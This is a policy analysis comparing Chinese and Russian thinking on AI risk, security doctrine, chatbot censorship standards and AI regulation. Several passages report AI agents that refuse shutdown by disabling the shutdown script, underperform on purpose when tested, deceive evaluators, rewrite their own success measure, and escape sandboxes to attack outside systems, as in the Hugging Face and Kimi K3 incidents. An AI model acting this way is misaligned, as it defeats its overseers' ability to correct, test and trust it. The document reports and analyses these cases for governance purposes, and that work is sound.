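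Philosophers come closer to the idea of losing control, though they use very different language from engineers. *Ethical codification for strong artificial intelligence as a dilemma of "impossible choice"* (2024), in the journal of Tula's Tolstoy Pedagogical University, presents two images of strong AI, one of them as an alienated double of humanity. It borrows the philosopher Alenka Zupančič's idea of a forced choice, which may cost a person the ability to choose. Applied to AI, this would mean that people could lose control by handing it over, without a machine seizing it. The article critiques the idea of writing ethics for such systems and does not estimate how likely the systems are.

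Scholars at institutes closer to foreign policy have been more interested in who writes the rules. *Discussions on Artificial Intelligence Ethics*, by Abramova, Milyaeva and colleagues at MGIMO (2021), surveys the debate by participant group. In another MGIMO paper (2022), the author stressed the importance of promoting national approaches to AI ethics internationally. The Russian International Affairs Council, a think tank, published a working paper by Karelov, Karlyuk and colleagues (2018) on the international and social consequences of AI.

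This interest in national approaches fits the suspicion Solovian reported among MGIMO researchers that the West wants to use AI to change how Russians think. But a scholar can suspect Western AI without calling catastrophic risk a Western distraction, and could easily believe that American companies are both manipulative and careless. These few papers can't show how common either view is among Russian scholars, and none of them amounts to a Russian school of thought on catastrophic risk.

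### Why Chinese leaders talk about it more

Chinese leaders raise loss of control more often than Putin does. This difference seems fairly recent. In 2021 both countries had nonbinding texts on loss of control. Xi Jinping later adopted the wording of the Chinese norms, while clause 2.9 of the Russian text received no comparable promotion. This is evidence against attributing the difference to a permanent feature of Russian political culture.

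One possible reason is that Russia trains few frontier models, the most capable general models at a given time. Companies that train them are usually the first to see strange behaviour and employ people to study it. Russia has GigaChat and Yandex's Alice AI, but too few advanced chips and specialists to compete with the leading developers. This could well explain a shortage of technical safety research. It explains political silence less convincingly, because a country that cannot inspect or correct other people's models has, if anything, more reason to fear that one of them will go wrong. The explanation does fit the timing of Putin's remarks about agents, which came after such systems were widely used, whoever had built them.

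The war in Ukraine has also reinforced Russia's focus on hostile foreigners, which dates back at least to the doctrine of 2000, because foreign suppliers really did leave. The war competes with everything else for money and officials' attention, and it gives the armed forces a reason to resist limits on autonomous systems. In November 2026, Putin described AI as a potentially more powerful weapon in human hands.

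Russia was also absent from the first AI safety summit, held at Bletchley Park in Britain in November 2023, where China signed the joint declaration. Summits give officials a common vocabulary and introduce scientists to one another, so Russia's absence probably had some effect. It cannot explain much by itself, because Gao Wen and other Chinese scientists were writing about catastrophic risk before the first summit. The absence was also tied to the war in Ukraine, which had made Russia an unlikely guest in Britain.

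The war and Russia's weak position in AI therefore look like better explanations than the summits, but there is too little evidence to say which of the two matters more. Part of the difference may also arise because Western researchers have spent years collecting and translating what Chinese scientists say about AI risk, but have paid much less attention to Russian scientists. Officials may also discuss the danger in private, as the Russian Security Council does with most threats, so a thin public record does not mean they are indifferent.

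## Which AI dangers does Chinese security doctrine name?

Chinese security officials treat AI above all as a possible threat to Communist Party rule. Their next concerns are cyberattacks, espionage, dependence on foreign technology and military disadvantage, much as in Russia. But in September 2026 a Chinese regulator also listed AI systems breaking out of their test environments, a danger that Russian doctrine barely mentions.

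### Political security comes first

Xi Jinping presented the holistic national security concept on 15 April 2014, at the first full meeting of the Central Commission for National Security, a party body he chairs. The concept treats all kinds of security as one whole, because trouble in one field can spread to another. The white paper *China's National Security in the New Era* (2025) names twenty fields, among them food, finance, the deep sea and the polar regions. The list ends with AI and data, and it can change as the country develops.

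Some fields carry more weight than others. The people's safety is the stated purpose of the whole system, and political security is its root. Political security means above all keeping the Communist Party in power and the socialist system in place. Officials must plan their work in every other field with this in mind and prevent "nonpolitical risks from evolving into political threats".

Bad medical advice from a popular chatbot starts as a consumer problem, but it becomes a political one if patients blame the government for approving the chatbot. Officials are supposed to step in before that happens. Almost any fault in a widely used AI system could become a security matter in this way.

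White papers are a means of public communication, as von Sydow (2025) points out in *Sources of instability*. The Chinese white paper released on 12 May 2025 is specific about foreign threats but vaguer about domestic ones. It is good evidence of the priorities Beijing wants to announce, but weaker evidence of what worries officials in private.

### How AI reached the security agenda

AI was on the leadership's security agenda two years before the white paper. On 30 May 2023 Xi chaired a national security meeting that called, in one sentence, for protecting political security and improving the security governance of online data and AI. The participants also wanted officials to assess AI's potential risks and keep the technology safe, reliable and controllable, according to the Associated Press' *China warns of artificial intelligence risks, calls for increased national security measures*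 (2023).

On the same day, hundreds of scientists and executives, including Sam Altman of OpenAI, signed a statement that AI could cause human extinction. The Beijing meeting shows that China's leaders wanted AI risks assessed, but it is poor evidence that they had extinction in mind. The phrase "worst-case and extreme scenarios", used at the meeting, referred to China's national security in general, and the sentence about AI began with political security.

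The instruction to assess potential risks was still in use in June 2026, when *以高水平安全护航人工智能高质量发展*, an article in the party's main newspaper, People's Daily, quoted Xi using almost the same words. The article also called AI a "key variable" for national security.

At their study session on AI in April 2025, Xi and the Politburo focused more on catching up. Xi told members to "face the gaps squarely" and to take the initiative in developing and governing AI, in a passage that the security scholar Zhu Qichao quotes in *AI Empowerment of National Security*. Xi also asked for better oversight. The white paper, published the next month, explains the urgency by calling a failure to develop "the greatest insecurity" in its Chinese text, which the official English version softens to "stagnation leads to insecurity".

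So a slowdown in AI would itself be a security risk. In a September 2026 essay, State Security Minister Chen Yixin repeated the official policy that innovation is the main driving force and security is "the baseline requirement" (translated in Cowhig, 2026, *2026: PRC State Security on AI and National Security*). The essay appeared while Beijing was rejecting American calls to slow AI development (Rao, 2026, *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development*).

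The 15th Five-Year Plan, for 2026 to 2030, also connects AI with growth and security. It lists AI first among its "frontier technologies", ahead of quantum computing and fusion energy, according to *Red Lines* (2026), a study from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. State security minister Chen Yixin wants AI governance to carry out the plan's reforms of the national security system, as the business magazine Caixin (2026) reported in *国安部长陈一新撰文谈人工智能治理*. The plan therefore gives his ministry a reason to claim a say in a technology that other ministries are supposed to promote.

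### How political security becomes a chatbot test

An instruction to protect political security gives engineers little guidance. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, turned it into tasks engineers can carry out in a set of standards for generative AI. It released the standards in March 2025, and they took effect on 1 November that year.

Developers must filter the training data and follow standard methods for labelling it. They must then build the bank of at least 2,000 test questions, covering every type of content the service generates and every language it supports, and update it at least once a month. They check the model's answers to these questions against the 31 listed risks. Finally, they file the model with the CAC, which must accept it before they can legally launch. Some of the 31 risks would be familiar from foreign safety tests. The violations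 of "core socialist values" at the top of the list include undermining national unity, promoting extremism and endangering national security.

Taiwan is an example of how a doctrine about the survival of the state can become a right answer that developers can train for. The party holds that Taiwan is part of China, so support for its separation counts as undermining national unity. A key body in the drafting of the standard helped write a set of sample questions, sold as a supplement to the standard, which classifies Taiwan's democratisation under that heading. When Alex Colville of the China Media Project put a question from the set to a model made by the Chinese company Zhipu, it replied that there was "no such thing" as a democratisation process in Taiwan.

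Other sample questions treat advocacy of human rights as a possible threat to state power, and academic research or public art as possible extremism. Colville also asked three Chinese chatbots, in English, to recommend exchange programmes for preserving Uyghur culture. Zhipu's GLM-4.5 and DeepSeek's R1 named none and praised the government's work. Alibaba's Qwen3 recommended some, along with government-sponsored initiatives.

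Colville ran this small test in July 2025, before the standard took effect, so it can't measure what the standard changed. It does show that developers were already controlling such answers. DeepSeek's reply came through an outside provider, OpenRouter, which suggests that the restriction was in the model itself and not just in a filter on DeepSeek's website.

A question bank is a sensible way to find forbidden answers. It is much less useful for testing an AI agent, which could answer all 2,000 questions correctly and still delete the wrong files. But the CAC already has the power to keep a model off the market, and it could add tests of behaviour to the same process.

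### What the Ministry of State Security warns about

The Ministry of State Security runs China's foreign intelligence and secret police. Its minister, Chen, published the essay in the CAC's journal on 13 September 2026. In *中国国家安全部部长：人工智能发展带来六大风险挑战* (2026), the finance portal JRJ reprinted a list of the six risks he described.

The first danger is to political security. Chen writes that more than 500 million people in China were using AI products by June 2026, and that hostile forces can now make fake audio, video and text cheaply and in bulk. He says these forces use automated fake accounts to spread political rumours and stir up antagonism, which he calls public-opinion and cognitive warfare. The number of users indicates how widely such material could spread, but not how much of it circulates or whether anyone believes it.

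The second risk is cyberattacks. Chen names two American models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber, as signs that attackers can find software flaws in bulk and combine them automatically. He is concerned about what the models can do and how little skill and money an attacker would need. Martin (2026) notes in *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* that Chen does not accuse anyone of having used either model against China.

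Leaks come third, and Chen describes three routes:

- Foreign intelligence agencies use AI to collect and analyse state data, trade secrets and personal information.
- Chinese users type sensitive material into foreign AI products, which sends it abroad.
- Open-source agents such as OpenClaw, nicknamed "the lobster" in China, can expose private data or let an outsider take over a device.

Chinese-made models would close only the second route, because the weakness Chen describes is in the agent's permissions and remains whichever model people connect. According to CNAS, when OpenClaw became a craze in March 2026, millions of people in China connected it to Chinese models such as Qwen, and every major Chinese technology company released its own version within days. Using a Chinese model could even increase the risk. CNAS cites an American government evaluation from September 2025 in which agents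 built on DeepSeek's models were twelve times as likely to follow malicious instructions as agents built on American models. CNAS wants a tougher American policy on Chinese AI, and the models in that evaluation are now old, but the result is a reason to doubt that domestic AI is automatically secure.

Chen's other three risks are foreign technology monopolies, disruption of social governance, and changes in warfare. Under social governance, he mentions opaque algorithms, poisoned training data, and automated decisions for which nobody is clearly responsible. These examples are the closest he comes to loss of control, but none of his six risks is about an AI system that resists correction by its own developers.

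### Sandbox escape and "tech hegemony" on one list

Twelve days before Chen's essay appeared, another official had included that danger. On 1 September 2026 Wang Lihong, a deputy director of the CAC's cybersecurity coordination bureau, described five kinds of AI risk to state television at a press conference for the national cybersecurity week. Taiyuan News, in *中央网信办：当前人工智能领域主要面临5方面安全风险挑战* (2026), carried the broadcaster's full report. In summary, Wang's five were:

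1. Technical weaknesses that developers cannot fully remove. AI systems reason in ways that people cannot follow, a tiny change in the input can produce a wrong result, and biased data can produce discriminatory answers.
2. A leap in capability. Some frontier models are much better at finding software flaws. In safety evaluations, agents have also got out of sandboxes (closed test environments), evaded safety limits and attacked real systems outside. Wang warned of "extreme loss of control".
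3. The spread of agents with wide permissions, such as OpenClaw. Attackers who take one over can use it to spy or to reach other machines.
4. Misuse and social disruption, including illegal content, easier access to ethically risky work in biology and genetics, and lower demand for some workers.
5. "Tech hegemony". Certain countries use export controls to block supply chains, publish false test reports to smear other countries' models, and spread their values through their dominance in training data.

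The second item contains two different dangers. One is misuse, such as a criminal using a model to find a flaw in a bank's software, where the model does what its user wants. The other is an agent that leaves its sandbox and attacks an outside system against its testers' wishes, which is much closer to what AI researchers call loss of control. This is still only part of the full argument about loss of control, since engineers may be able to stop and repair the agent afterwards.

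Wang took these incidents seriously even though the evidence came from unnamed technology companies. In the fifth item, however, Wang accuses foreigners of inventing test results. These positions are compatible, because a company that admits a fault in its own model is more believable than a rival government that reports one in someone else's. Wang did not say which reports were false. According to CNAS, the US Commerce Department had published three assessments of Chinese models by June 2026, and such reports are obvious candidates. A foreign safety test that finds a real fault in a Chinese model could face the same accusation.

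Putting both kinds of danger on one list has practical advantages. The CAC decides which chatbots can launch, so its officials are well placed to ask for evidence about sandbox escape too. They also don't have to choose between worrying about America and worrying about the technology. But the remedies have little in common. Better containment and monitoring would help with a runaway agent, but Chinese chips would help only with export controls. If money or attention runs short, an agency could work on self-reliance alone and still claim to be dealing with AI risk.

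Wang ranks well below Chen and was answering a television reporter during a public education campaign, so the answer carries limited weight. But Xi himself had called for AI to remain "always under human control" in a speech in Shanghai on 17 July, which Xinhua quoted at length in *强化风险意识 确保安全可控* (2026). Concern about loss of control therefore has support from the top, even though the minister of state security left it out of his six risks two months later. Most likely, each agency listed the dangers it deals with, since the CAC tests and approves models and the ministry handles counter-espionage.

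### Dependence, and who stretches "national security"

Wang's complaint about export controls reflects a weakness that Beijing admits more readily in Chinese than in English. The Chinese text of the white paper says that others still control some of China's key core technologies and that its economic recovery is not yet secure. The English version omits both admissions and moves directly to natural disasters and accidents. Both versions later list high-end chips among the fields in which China is mobilising national resources for a breakthrough.

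Zhu argues that dependence on the leading country in AI would be a security problem as well as an economic one, because AI improves intelligence analysis, military decisions and the protection of infrastructure. The leader gains in all of these fields, while a country that relies on it falls behind in them, and the leader can then use its advantage to apply pressure. Zhu accuses certain major powers of building "small yards with high fences", meaning that they guard a few important technologies very tightly.

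Chen argues that, in the name of "safeguarding national security", governments impose technical controls, dominate industry standards, build closed ecosystems and put foreign firms on entity lists, which restrict what suppliers may sell them. The threat is real, since export controls are meant to slow their target down. But China is in a much stronger position than Russia. CNAS counts at least seven Chinese developers of advanced models. In February 2026 one of them, Zhipu, released GLM-5, which works with Huawei's chips and scored just behind the leading American models of the time on popular coding tests.

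In his July speech, Xi asked countries to oppose those that stretch the concept of national security in AI and put their own security above that of others. His own government recognizes twenty fields of national security, which seems at odds with that request. The white paper argues that China's concept is comprehensive but not an "overstretching" of security, because it protects the country's survival and development and does not seek absolute security.

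That answer is not very convincing by itself, because almost any government could give it. A better but still partial defence would be that China's broad definition mostly affects people inside China, while American export controls affect other countries. It is only partial because the white paper counts export controls and reciprocal countermeasures among China's own mechanisms for protecting data, and Chen's warning about leaks gives officials a reason to discourage foreign AI products.

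American critics make much the same complaint about Chinese AI. CNAS warns that Chinese models carry party ideology into foreign software and create dependence that Beijing could exploit. Much of this matches Wang's fifth item with the countries reversed. Both sides treat AI as a security issue and object to the other doing the same.

### AI law in late 2026

In late September 2026 China still had no comprehensive AI law and was regulating AI through ministry rules, court guidance and amendments to existing laws. Zou Xuegeng, who teaches at the China University of Political Science and Law, describes the main measures in *以网络安全法治护航人工智能健康发展* (2026) and presents the approach as gradual, with officials revising the rules as they gain experience.

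China's amended Cybersecurity Law took effect on 1 January 2026. Article 20 commits the state to support AI research, training data and computing infrastructure, and to improve ethical norms, risk monitoring and safety supervision. It is the first general provision on AI in a Chinese national law; most earlier rules came from ministries. The amendments also raised the penalties for network operators that neglect their security duties. In the most serious cases, an operator can be fined up to 10 million yuan, and the individuals directly responsible up to 1 million.

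The Supreme People's Court added guidance on AI disputes on 7 September. Courts should generally ask whether somebody was at fault, considering how the system was used, how autonomous it was and how transparent its technology was. Creating and publishing a recognisable digital likeness of a person without consent violates that person's rights. A company whose chatbot defames someone becomes liable if it fails to act in time after the victim notifies it. Separate rules, more than a year old by then, require labels on AI-generated content.

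Most of this deals with familiar harms, such as face-swapping, voice cloning and fraud. The court's reference to autonomy could matter more as agents spread, although Zou expects judges to work out its meaning case by case. Risk monitoring under Article 20 could also cover sandbox escape, but the article is too general for a developer to learn from it what to test or when to stop.

Chen complains that existing laws often lag behind the technology, and he called for a full system to prevent and control AI risks, according to China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026). In Shanghai, Xi had asked for laws, technical monitoring, risk warnings and emergency response. New legislation is therefore likely, either as one AI law or as further amendments. Until it passes, a Chinese company whose agent attacked someone else's network would probably be held responsible under general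 cybersecurity and liability rules, which lawmakers wrote mainly with human wrongdoers in mind.

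## How seriously does China take loss of control?

Chinese leaders take loss of control seriously enough to mention it in speeches, and official technical documents now describe AI systems that have refused to shut down or deceived their testers. But this has created few firm duties for companies. By late 2026, Chinese regulators had given developers of AI agents a lot of advice, but the tests a chatbot had to pass before launch still mainly checked its answers. Beijing was also rejecting calls to slow down.

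### From scientists to the Politburo

The idea that humans could lose control of AI reached Chinese policy through scientists who also advise the government. Sheehan dates the first hint of it in official texts to September 2021, when the science ministry's expert committee published ethical norms on human control. Xue Lan, a public policy scholar at Tsinghua University, chaired the committee.

Andrew Yao, a Turing Award winner who also teaches at Tsinghua, worked more with foreigners. In October 2023 he founded the International Dialogues on AI Safety with Zhang Ya-Qin of Tsinghua and the foreign computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. The group had held five meetings by April 2026, according to *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤* (2026), a news item from Zhang's institute. At the 2025 meeting in Shanghai, Chinese and foreign scientists called for red lines and for research into AI that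 is safe by design. Even these scientists worry about misuse as well as AI acting on its own. Their 2026 meeting in London was about misuse, and participants warned that within a year people with limited skills might have some of the cyberattack methods that only states have now.

The most direct link between this concern and China's leadership is Zheng Nanning, the expert who briefed the Politburo on AI in April 2025. That July, he warned at the World AI Conference in Shanghai that AI systems able to improve themselves could escape control, according to *Special Edition* by Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation. It is not publicly known whether he told the Politburo the same thing. Xi's remarks at the briefing were mostly about catching up, but the leaders had heard from someone who took the danger seriously.

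In January 2025, Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang, one of the party's seven top officials, warned the World Economic Forum in Davos against unrestrained competition in AI, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025). A race between countries could make loss of control more likely, because developers in a hurry test less. But China also faces export controls on chips, which give it other reasons to want less intense competition, so Ding's speech is only indirect evidence of concern about loss of control.

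A month later, at the AI summit in Paris, leading Chinese institutions launched the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA). They presented it as China's counterpart to the AI safety institutes that Britain and other governments had set up. Foreign institutes can talk to it, but it is a network of existing organisations and cannot keep a model off the market. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* predicted that a new world AI organisation, since founded as WAICO, would replace CnAISDA as China's main vehicle for AI safety.

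In November 2025 Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge led a report by about 40 experts for the World Internet Conference, which the CAC organises. They wrote that AI could endanger "even human survival" and proposed international emergency procedures under which governments could suspend risky experiments and halt a model's deployment. This is much stronger than anything Chinese leaders had said. But Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* points out that the official summaries of the conference's main sessions barely mentioned AI and did not cover AI safety.

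### Xi's speech and the three Frameworks

The AI Safety Governance Framework, which the standards body TC260 has published every September since 2024, is the best record of how official thinking has changed. TC260 wrote it to carry out Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative, according to the English edition, SESEC's *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024).

Version 1.0 of the Framework treated loss of control as a distant possibility. TC260 could not rule out that future AI might obtain outside resources by itself, copy itself, become self-aware and seek power, and so compete with humans for control. Version 2.0, in 2025, added that this could begin with a sudden, unexpected "leap" in intelligence, and made "preventing loss of control" one of the Framework's principles. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) cites an expert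 commentary on the CAC's website that explained this principle as a guard against threats to human survival. Sheehan and Singer also saw growing concern over loss of control in version 2.0, whose remedies included the circuit breakers and one-click control.

Some of the Framework's vocabulary then appeared in Xi's speech at the World AI Conference on 17 July 2026. Safety was the second of his four proposals, after open cooperation on innovation. Xi repeated a nearly three-year-old demand that AI remain under human control, but he also asked governments to pay close attention to AI's "intrinsic" and "derivative" risks, two of the Framework's categories. Intrinsic risks come from weaknesses in the technology itself, while derivative risks are its wider effects on society, such as lost jobs.

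The framework soon borrowed from Xi's speech in turn. According to Xinhuanet's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), TC260 wrote version 3.0 with research institutes and companies under the CAC's guidance and released it on 14 September. Its preface opens with a sentence from the speech, and its principle on loss of control repeats almost word for word the safeguards Xi had asked for.

In TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), loss of control is no longer only a future scenario. Among the intrinsic risks, TC260 lists models that take system privileges or outside resources without permission, deceive their evaluators, hide their real abilities or refuse instructions. A separate box describes three kinds of incident from industry reports:

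- After a user ordered it to shut down, a model refused, and changed or disabled the shutdown script so that it could continue its task.
- A model that recognised a test did worse on purpose, or concealed what it had done, to get a better evaluation.
- A model that wanted a higher test score broke out of its isolated environment and into a real system outside.

The third probably refers to the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI agents escaped and broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. A month later, Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, got around a sandbox at Britain's AI Security Institute, so Chinese officials have reason to worry about Chinese models too.

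TC260 concludes that such behaviour makes AI harder to control and interrupt, and makes safety test results harder to trust. Unreliable tests are a particular problem for regulators, because if a model can recognise a test and behave well during it, passing is weak evidence of how the model will behave after launch.

In the preface, TC260 also writes that AI has begun to speed up its own development, and that the possibility that this will outrun human prediction and control deserves "attention and vigilance". It wants to work towards agreed guidelines for catastrophic AI risks.

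But TC260's list of intrinsic risks also includes "certain countries" using export controls to cut off supplies of chips and software. An official who quotes Xi on intrinsic risk could therefore be referring to either a model that lies to its testers or an American embargo. In its opening principles, TC260 also calls AI innovation and development the "first priority", and describes preventing risk as the starting point and goal of governance.

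The remedies have become more detailed. Officials are to grade risks by where people use a system, how capable it is and how widely it has spread, and then match the safeguards to the grade. New products can be tested in regulatory sandboxes, where the authorities supervise them and tolerate some mistakes. An appendix of about nine pages covers only how to manage the risks of AI agents.

None of this is binding. Wen Yuheng, who teaches AI law at the China University of Political Science and Law, told state television that regulators may use the Framework as a yardstick when supervising companies (published in English as China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary*, 2026). A company that depends on the CAC's approval still has good reason to follow the Framework's advice.

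### One sentence in the party's theory journal

The strongest public warning about loss of control so far appeared in an article published on 16 November 2026 in Qiushi, the party's theory journal. *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* (roughly, "How to meet the practical challenges of global AI governance"; Qing Yuan, 2026) is mostly about diplomacy, and the warning is one sentence in a paragraph on cross-border risks.

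Qing first lists faked recordings of politicians, automated attacks on city water and power systems, and military AI that leaves commanders less time to decide. Qing then writes that, more alarming still, frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints. Qing adds that if AI systems improved themselves faster and faster, in an "intelligence explosion", they might develop goals that people did not expect and could even threaten human survival.

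The first part of this statement is about the present, and incidents such as Kimi K3's support it. The second part is a forecast, for which Qing offers no evidence. Together, they contain most of the usual argument about loss of control. Chinese officials have often used "controllable" loosely, but here the meaning is clear.

According to the LessWrong post *Trump on superintelligence* (November 2026), Matt Sheehan called this the strongest language on existential risk in an outlet this authoritative. The commentary on the CAC's website had already mentioned threats to human survival, so the idea was less new. Like anything in a party journal, the essay indicates the official line rather than a decision.

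Qing argues that no country can manage these risks alone because they cross borders. He criticises international rule-making as slow and fragmented, and faults "certain countries" for imposing export controls and forming exclusive clubs. According to the essay, the resulting mistrust has delayed work on military AI, open-source sharing and joint risk assessment.

Qing proposes that governments first cooperate in "low-sensitivity" areas such as climate warnings, public health monitoring, disaster relief and AI services that improve people's everyday lives. Successful projects would build trust, and governments could then move on to harder subjects.

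This is a sensible way to repair a bad relationship, but a joint flood-warning system would teach two governments very little about stopping an agent that resists shutdown. The plan makes sense if the dangerous systems are decades away, but much less if models are already escaping their constraints, as Qing says. Other proposals in the essay are more relevant, such as developing and sharing tools that identify risks and trace software flaws, but Qing doesn't connect them with an intelligence explosion.

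Qing wants innovation and risk control to advance together, with room for industry to experiment, and does not ask anyone to slow down. The essay mentions safety red lines that nobody may cross but does not define them. At the end, it compares AI to a fine horse that people must learn to ride.

In September, Anthropic's chief executive called for slower AI development. The state newspaper Global Times dismissed the idea as a Cold War tactic. Wen called it one-sided in the full Chinese interview, which Huaqiao's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026) reprints. When the interviewer mentioned American worries about China's progress in AI, Wen replied that this progress need not threaten American security. He did not discuss whether slower development would make AI easier to control.

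### A think tank's lower ranking

The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the industry ministry, ranked loss of control much lower in a November 2025 report. CAICT matters because it helps write standards and tests AI models. According to Concordia AI's summary, CAICT set priorities based on how severe a harm would be, how likely it is, and how mature the technology involved is.

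CAICT gave high priority to risks that are both severe and already present in today's systems. It gave medium priority to data leaks from customer-service chatbots, because they happen often but do limited damage. It gave "medium-low" priority to loss of control over artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broadly human abilities. CAICT rated the possible harm as very high, but considered the technology immature and loss of control unlikely to happen soon.

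A ministry with limited staff has to deal with everyday problems first, and CAICT did call for long-term monitoring and technical preparation. But the method can give too little priority to rare events that would cause enormous, irreversible damage. Immature technology is also a doubtful reason to wait, because safeguards may take years to develop.

Some of the evidence behind the ranking was poor too. To illustrate the risk of self-awareness, CAICT cited a case in which AI agents talked to each other in a non-human language. But computers routinely exchange data in formats that people cannot read, and this is not generally taken as a sign of consciousness.

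CAICT's tests at that time concentrated on misuse. CAICT examined 15 open-source coding models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.AI (formerly Zhipu) and rated nine as medium risk and two as high. People without expertise got working attack code from the models in 32.7 per cent of attempts. CAICT also observed that foreign tests focus more on frontier risks and malicious intentions, while Chinese tests emphasise compliance with Chinese laws, policies and values.

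The ranking is somewhat out of date, because it came eight months before the Hugging Face break-in. In its January 2026 governance report, *人工智能安全治理研究报告*, CAICT acknowledged that defences for AI were still at an exploratory stage and that safety was getting harder to test. The following month it released a new version of its safety benchmark with tests for deception, self-awareness and loss of control, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*. The tests let CAICT measure parts of the danger, which it may still rank below data leaks.

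### Building AI that improves itself

Chinese researchers also work openly on recursive self-improvement, the technology that Qiushi associates with an intelligence explosion. Ma Xingjun of Fudan University leads a team studying what he calls a "safe" form of it. In an interview for *当AI开始自己升级自己，人类如何握住方向盘？* (Zhang, 2026), Ma described an AI system that reported a task as finished when it had actually changed the measure of success. He added that when the code and reports become too long to check, people can only ask the AI, and they can't be sure that its answer is true.

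Ma thinks that talk of an "AI doomsday" is exaggerated and that AI is still essentially a tool. But he also expects keeping AI under human control to become a real problem if developers do not set clear safety limits, and he wants safety to be part of a model's basic training. Many American developers hold a similar mix of views. OpenAI, for instance, said in September 2026 that nobody should pursue fully autonomous self-improvement unless it could be done safely. The fact that Chinese researchers work on self-improvement is therefore weak evidence that they don't take the danger seriously.

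Chinese commentators have proposed much stricter rules than the government has. In July 2026 a columnist for the Economic Observer, a business newspaper, criticised OpenAI's and Anthropic's own proposals because they concentrate on a model's abilities and on catastrophic harm, and do not break up the loop in which AI improves AI. The column, reprinted as Huxiu's *当AI开始自己造自己* (2026), suggests five levels of control:

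1. AI that gives ordinary help with research needs no extra limits.
2. AI that optimises towards a fixed goal has to run in isolation and keep logs.
3. AI that proposes its own hypotheses and changes a model's structure gets limited resources and permissions, and must pass outside tests.
4. AI that does most of the research needs a special licence and continuous audits.
5. Nobody may develop complete self-improvement without supervision, and every experiment needs the highest security and a joint international evaluation.

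The columnist also wants to stop any one system from proposing a change, carrying it out and then judging the result. That rule would have directly addressed Ma's problem, because the AI could not have rewritten the measure of its own success. People would have to approve every major change before deployment.

The weak point is that the levels are hard to tell apart. A company could describe the same system as a level-two optimiser or a level-three researcher, and only someone with access to its internal work would know which it was. The columnist therefore wants outside bodies to have real access to models and to logs that nobody can alter. The columnist thinks competition makes voluntary restraint unlikely, and says no leading AI company had slowed down on its own because of warnings about risk.

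### Have the warnings become duties?

The guidelines on AI agents that the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) issued jointly with other bodies in May 2026 come closest to regulating loss of control. They name "operational loss of control" as a security risk. Developers are to get better at detecting, intervening in, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour by agents, and users should keep the final say over agents' autonomous decisions. But guidelines carry less force than a law, and a requirement to get better at something is hard to enforce.

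Testing is less advanced than the Framework might suggest. Li Yangchun, whose research institute helped draft version 3.0, described a system in which companies assess themselves, third parties check the results and regulators carry out spot checks. But Wang Zhiwei, of the CAC's data and technology centre, says in China National Radio's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026) that China still lacks, and urgently needs, regular specialist tests for contaminated training data, back doors in open-source components and the strength of safety guardrails. Testing whether a model is deceiving its evaluators is harder than any of these.

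Chinese standards let developers commission outside safety assessments, and they envisage independent researchers examining open models. The Straits Times reports that Anthropic has proposed putting independent monitors inside AI companies but China has not.

When Beijing wants compliance, as it does on political content, it requires developers to pass a bank of test questions before launch. Its advice on runaway agents sets no comparable test. This may be partly because nobody, in China or elsewhere, has a reliable test for an agent that resists correction, whereas a forbidden answer about Taiwan is easy to recognise. The advice could become binding fairly quickly, since TC260's earlier work on labelling AI content became binding within about a year.

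There is little sign so far that concern about loss of control has delayed Chinese models. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* reported in September 2026 that Z.AI was releasing its newest model, GLM-5.3, in stages. A staged release limits who can use a finished model, which can give the developer time to find faults before everyone has it, but it does not slow work on the next model.

China's financial commitment is harder to judge, because speeches and standards documents don't set budgets. Ma explained that companies alone may not spend enough. His team looks for the one case in ten thousand that ordinary training misses, and finding it can be expensive, with no certain commercial return. Public funding would therefore be a better sign of commitment than further warnings.

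New legislation could make a bigger difference. Sun Xiaobo, the senior foreign ministry official for AI, told a UN meeting in August 2026 that China was speeding up research into broader AI laws. Zhou Hui, a legal scholar at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences who led the drafting of a model AI law, wants such legislation to be followed by a "safety valve" that would let the State Council, China's cabinet, temporarily halt the development or deployment of particular high-risk AI technologies. He wants strict conditions on this power to prevent abuse by officials. He also concedes that Chinese lawyers disagree about whether the country needs a comprehensive AI law.

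Even without the safety valve, Beijing could probably stop a Chinese company, because officials already have so much power over business. Writing the conditions into law would still be useful, because developers and foreign governments would know in advance which AI behaviour China considers dangerous enough to stop.

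## What do the two countries' military writers fear from AI?

Chinese and Russian military writers mostly fear that the United States will use AI better than their own countries do. Chinese officers also write a good deal about AI misleading their own commanders, while Russian military writers worry that it could help an enemy destroy Russia's nuclear weapons before Russia could fire them. Both groups publish much less about AI systems that might resist correction.

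### Two ways of imagining war

*A Eurasian Paradigm of Intelligent Warfare?* (Puranen and Kukkola, 2025) is the broadest comparison of the two literatures. It covers material published between January 2014 and October 2024, mainly military periodicals and foreign policy journals on the Russian side, and academic books, journal articles and the military press on the Chinese side. Puranen and Kukkola marked the references to AI, grouped them by theme, and condensed the themes into seven Russian and six Chinese "core assumptions".

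A country's "paradigm of warfare" is its set of shared assumptions about what war is like, which weapons and methods work, which threats matter and when force is legitimate. Puranen and Kukkola take the idea from Thomas Kuhn, the philosopher who argued that scientists work within a shared model until they meet too many results it can't explain. Wars test an army's paradigm as experiments test a scientific one. After the 1991 Gulf War, for example, many armies concluded that technology had transformed fighting.

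Russian and Chinese military writers both expect AI to speed up command, control large numbers of unmanned weapons and help manipulate the enemy. They expect the first country to develop these capabilities to gain a decisive advantage, and they measure themselves against American plans to link every sensor to every weapon.

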